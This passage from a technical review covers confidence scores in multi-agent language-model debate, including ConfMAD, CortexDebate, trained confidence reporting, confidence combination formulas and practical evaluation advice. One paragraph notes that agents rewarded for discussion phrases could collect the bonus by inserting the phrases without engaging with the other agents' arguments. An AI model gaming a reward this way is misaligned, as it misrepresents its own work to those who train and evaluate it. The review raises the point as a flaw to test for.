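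A later test was much less favourable. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, ran ConfMAD with smaller models on five tasks. It scored 3 to 8 F1 points lower than the better model alone on reading questions, hate-speech detection and two sets of questions about a writer's stance, but gained about 4 points on college-level MMLU questions. Debate without confidence had almost the same losses and gains, so sharing confidence added little.

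### CortexDebate: limiting the loudest agents

One of the two ways Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) limit an overconfident agent's influence in *CortexDebate* is by replacing its initial confidence using fixed thresholds. Confidence of 80% or more becomes 80%, confidence from 60% up to 80% becomes 60%, and confidence below 30% becomes 30%. An agent that says 99% then counts no more than one that says 81%, even if the difference between them is real. The thresholds also don't depend on how accurate a model is.

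The software then decides which agents read which. It scores each pair by multiplying the speaker's estimated ability (based on its size and amount of training text), its average confidence and the difference between the two agents' views, then dividing by a measure of how seldom the speaker has taken part. Each agent reads only the speakers whose score is at least average. As printed, the formula divides by zero in the first round, so the software must treat that round differently.

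Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 69.4% across eight benchmarks with this method and about 58% with a vote. The vote used one answer from each model, while the debate could run for up to five more rounds. Each benchmark contributed only 100 questions.

Choosing whom to read by the agents' own confidence gave 62.1%, slightly worse than the 62.7% Sun and colleagues got from the sparse layout without confidence ratings. Choosing by the agents' ratings of one another gave 66.7%. Sun and colleagues didn't test the confidence thresholds separately, so the thresholds may not have contributed to the gain.

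An agent's record can also be used in place of its own confidence. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes a system that looks up similar past debates and marks an agent's answer as reliable if that agent was usually right in them. The system requires a store of past debates with known answers.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

ConfMAD prompts agents to heed confidence but can't ensure that they use it well. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trained models both to report their own confidence and to use that of others. Five copies of a model debated for five rounds, each giving an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, and a vote decided the result.

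Training began with a short supervised stage that used agreement among repeated answers as the confidence label. Reinforcement learning with a logarithmic score then improved calibration. In the final stage, the model received other agents' answers and confidence, and was rewarded for a right answer and for calibrated confidence.

Training worked better on questions the model got right about half the time than on easy ones. On easy questions, most attempts were right with a confidence of 10, so they earned the same reward and the model had little to learn from. Training on the harder questions reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.26 to 0.17 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76.

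The researchers also tried starting the debate with more varied answers. They sampled ten and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91%. The table averages accuracy over six benchmarks, two of which were not used in training.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
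| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, trained without a confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate with trained confidence beat the vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. With varied starting answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 and 0.9 points over training on correctness alone. These gains are small given that the debate used 25 responses per question and the vote only five. A vote over 25 answers might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

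The problem of agents giving bare answers instead of discussing appeared in the final stage of training, where the reward did not require discussion. To counter this, the researchers added a bonus of up to 5 points for phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "convinced", compared with 10 for a right answer and 3 for confidence.

An agent could earn that bonus by inserting the phrases without considering anyone's argument. A better test would change the other agents' answers or confidence and check whether the agent's response changes appropriately.

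### One confidence for the whole system

After a discussion, the user needs a single confidence score for the final answer, but the winning agent's own score does not account for what the other agent said. Elahi and colleagues combine the evidence from two agents. Each agent answers, reads the other's reasoning once, and answers again.

Their software first recalibrates all the confidence scores. It accepts an agent's revised answer only if the log-odds of its confidence have risen by more than a fitted threshold, and otherwise keeps the original. It then combines the two remaining confidences, c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is the higher:

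If the agents agree: c₁c₂/[c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

If they disagree: c₁(1 − c₂)/[c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]

When two agents disagree, the more confident agent's answer wins. If one agent is 80% confident and the other is 70% confident, their combined confidence is 90% if they agree and 63% if they don't.

These formulas assume that the agents' evidence is independent, which is unlikely after they have read each other's reasoning. The researchers therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on graded answers. The median discount was 0.65, which lowers the 90% in the example to 81% and the 63% to 59%. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, so agreement after a discussion should nearly always be trusted less than the formulas imply.

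The study covered 30 combinations of model pair and task. The discount reduced the method's average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It barely changed the ranking of answers, because it works like temperature scaling. The method ranked answers significantly better than a single model, ordinary debate or debate held only after a disagreement.

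Both steps were necessary, because filtering the revisions or combining the scores did much less on its own. The method also avoided the large accuracy losses of ordinary debate, though it was not consistently more accurate than the better model alone. Its main benefit is a more useful confidence score. The study covered only pairs of agents and a single exchange, so a developer with more than two agents would have to test the method again.

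### Whether a debater's confidence tracks its reasoning

An agent may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and its confidence might help expose this. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this on essay scoring. One GPT-4o mini agent argued for a range of scores, and another looked for faults in its argument. GPT-5-mini then graded both agents' reasoning, and the researchers compared those grades with the token probabilities in each argument.

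The average correlation between token probabilities and quality was 0.34 for the agent making the case and 0.18 for the critic. Token probabilities also identified severe failures, such as invented evidence, much better in the first agent's output (AUROC 0.80) than in the critic's (0.63). Keramati and colleagues tried many summaries of the token probabilities and reported the strongest correlation for each measure of quality, so the true relationships are probably weaker.

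Both agents' token probabilities started high, fell sharply within about 50 tokens, levelled off and became erratic near the end. An average over the whole response hides this pattern. In the level stretch, the critic's probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the other agent's. The researchers suggest that a critic has more directions to take, so a lower score need not mean a worse criticism. Using the same confidence cut-off for both roles could therefore discard good objections.

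The study used one task, one model family and one AI judge, with no check against the correct essay scores. It offers little support for using token probabilities to decide which side of a factual debate is right.

### When discussion is worth its cost

For questions with short answers, a vote is a better starting point than a debate. The models don't need to exchange messages, their calls can run in parallel, and the share of matching answers provides a confidence score. If there is only enough compute for one response, a single model with recalibrated confidence can be used instead.

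Discussion is most likely to help when the agents are different models, their first answers disagree, and an argument can expose a mistake. In Elahi and colleagues' experiments, debating only after a disagreement avoided most of the losses from ordinary debate and raised the F1 score by about 5 points on hate-speech detection and 3 on MMLU. One exchange is usually enough to tell whether discussion helps.

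When Choi and colleagues tried discussion on news summaries, the scores hardly changed between rounds, even though discussion might seem more useful for open-ended writing, which has no simple majority answer.

Before adopting discussion, a developer should run it on graded questions and measure:

- **Accuracy at equal cost.** The comparison should include a vote with the same computing budget and a larger model answering once.
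- **Answers corrected and spoiled.** If discussion corrects 12 answers in 100 and spoils 10, the net gain is only two, and a rule for when to debate might keep more of the corrections.
- **Who is more confident in a disagreement.** When exactly one of two agents is right, it should have the higher confidence clearly more than half the time. Otherwise, sharing the scores is unlikely to help.
- **Confidence before and after.** If it rises as much on wrong answers as on right ones, the developer should use the first-round scores or fit a new recalibration function to the final ones.
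- **The system's final confidence.** Its ECE and AUROC should beat those of the share of matching answers in an ordinary vote, which costs less to obtain.
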